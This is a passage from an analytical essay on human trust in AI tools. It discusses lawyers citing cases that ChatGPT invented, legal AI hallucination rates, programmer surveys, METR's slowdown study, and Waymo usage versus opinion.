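Court records like this one are unusually informative because judges ask people to explain themselves. The lawyer testified that he had believed ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own", so he trusted it and did not merely use it to save time. His colleague, who signed the brief, had not used ChatGPT. He relied on the lawyer, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years. ChatGPT's mistake therefore reached the court through his trust in a person, which a questionnaire about AI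 would not have detected.

Many more cases followed. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which courts dealt with material that AI had invented. It passed 500 cases in November 2025. Many of them involve people who represented themselves and may not have been able to afford a lawyer.

The number is good evidence that some people rely on AI without checking it, even when a judge and an opponent are likely to notice. It cannot show how common this is, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-assisted research. If 500 came from 10,000 such filings, the rate would be one in 20, but if they came from a million, it would be one in 2,000. The database leaves out both lawyers who checked their citations and invented citations that nobody caught. A rising count could also mean that judges have started to look harder.

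Tests of legal AI do not fill this gap. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, tested research tools from the two largest legal publishers and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. These figures include answers that misdescribed a real case, not just those that invented one. Many of the people in Charlotin's database used general chatbots rather than these tools, and both kinds of product have changed considerably since 2024.

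Overtrust is easier to establish here than with driverless cars, because a lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes, while a passenger can't inspect a car's software. Whatever the tool's error rate, skipping that check was unjustified when a client's case depended on it.

### Programmers who use tools they distrust

Many programmers, by contrast, use AI tools or plan to even though they distrust the output. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed about 49,000 of them in 2025. It found that 84% used AI tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output and 33% trusted it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% used AI tools or planned to but distrusted the output.

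This can be sensible. In the earlier example, where a mistake did four times as much harm as a correct answer did good, the break-even point was 80%. If the programmer runs every piece of code through tests that catch the mistakes, a wrong answer only wastes her time, which does perhaps a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good. The break-even point then falls to 0.25/1.25, or 20%. A tool that is right only 30% of the time would be worth using, even though she would be correct to distrust every answer it gave.

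Likewise, a chatbot that sometimes invents cases could still help the lawyer find real ones, if he looked up every case it gave him.

The argument depends on how good the tests are. They cover only the situations somebody thought of, and code that passes them may still contain a security flaw. In that case the harm is as large as before, and the programmer may be less careful because the tests gave her confidence. A survey about trust in AI output would not detect this, because she places too much trust in her own testing.

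Programmers can also overrate an AI tool even when they distrust its code. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers carry out 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is a poor guide to their present value. The misjudgement is still instructive because the programmers were doing their real work and could see every line the AI had written. They could test whether the code ran, but they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI.

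### Separating trust from other reasons for use

Heavy use of a system does not show that people trust it. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. Even if each ride had a different passenger, those passengers would make up only about 0.2% of American adults. Some may trust the car, while others may want to avoid talking to a driver or have no other way home.

Institutions also pressure people to use AI. A programmer may use an AI tool because her manager counts how often she does. Ecancer reports that the trial's researchers thought their results could justify using AI in screening, partly because radiologists are in short supply. A clinic with too few radiologists might adopt the system whatever its staff or patients thought of it. A woman who wanted screening there could then refuse the AI only if the clinic offered a reading without it.

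People's opinion of a system and their willingness to use it can move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while their willingness to consider using it rose. Waymo's expansion to more cities may explain the rise, since people have little reason to consider a taxi that doesn't operate where they live.

Researchers could learn more by watching what happens when people's options change. If a ride-hailing company let women choose a female driver and fewer women took driverless taxis, fear of harassment would explain part of the earlier use. If a software company stopped requiring its programmers to use an AI tool and most kept using it, the requirement would probably not have been their main reason, although habit might be. To find out whether they trusted the tool, the company would also have to record how often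 they checked its work, and even then a programmer with a deadline might skip checking code she did not trust.
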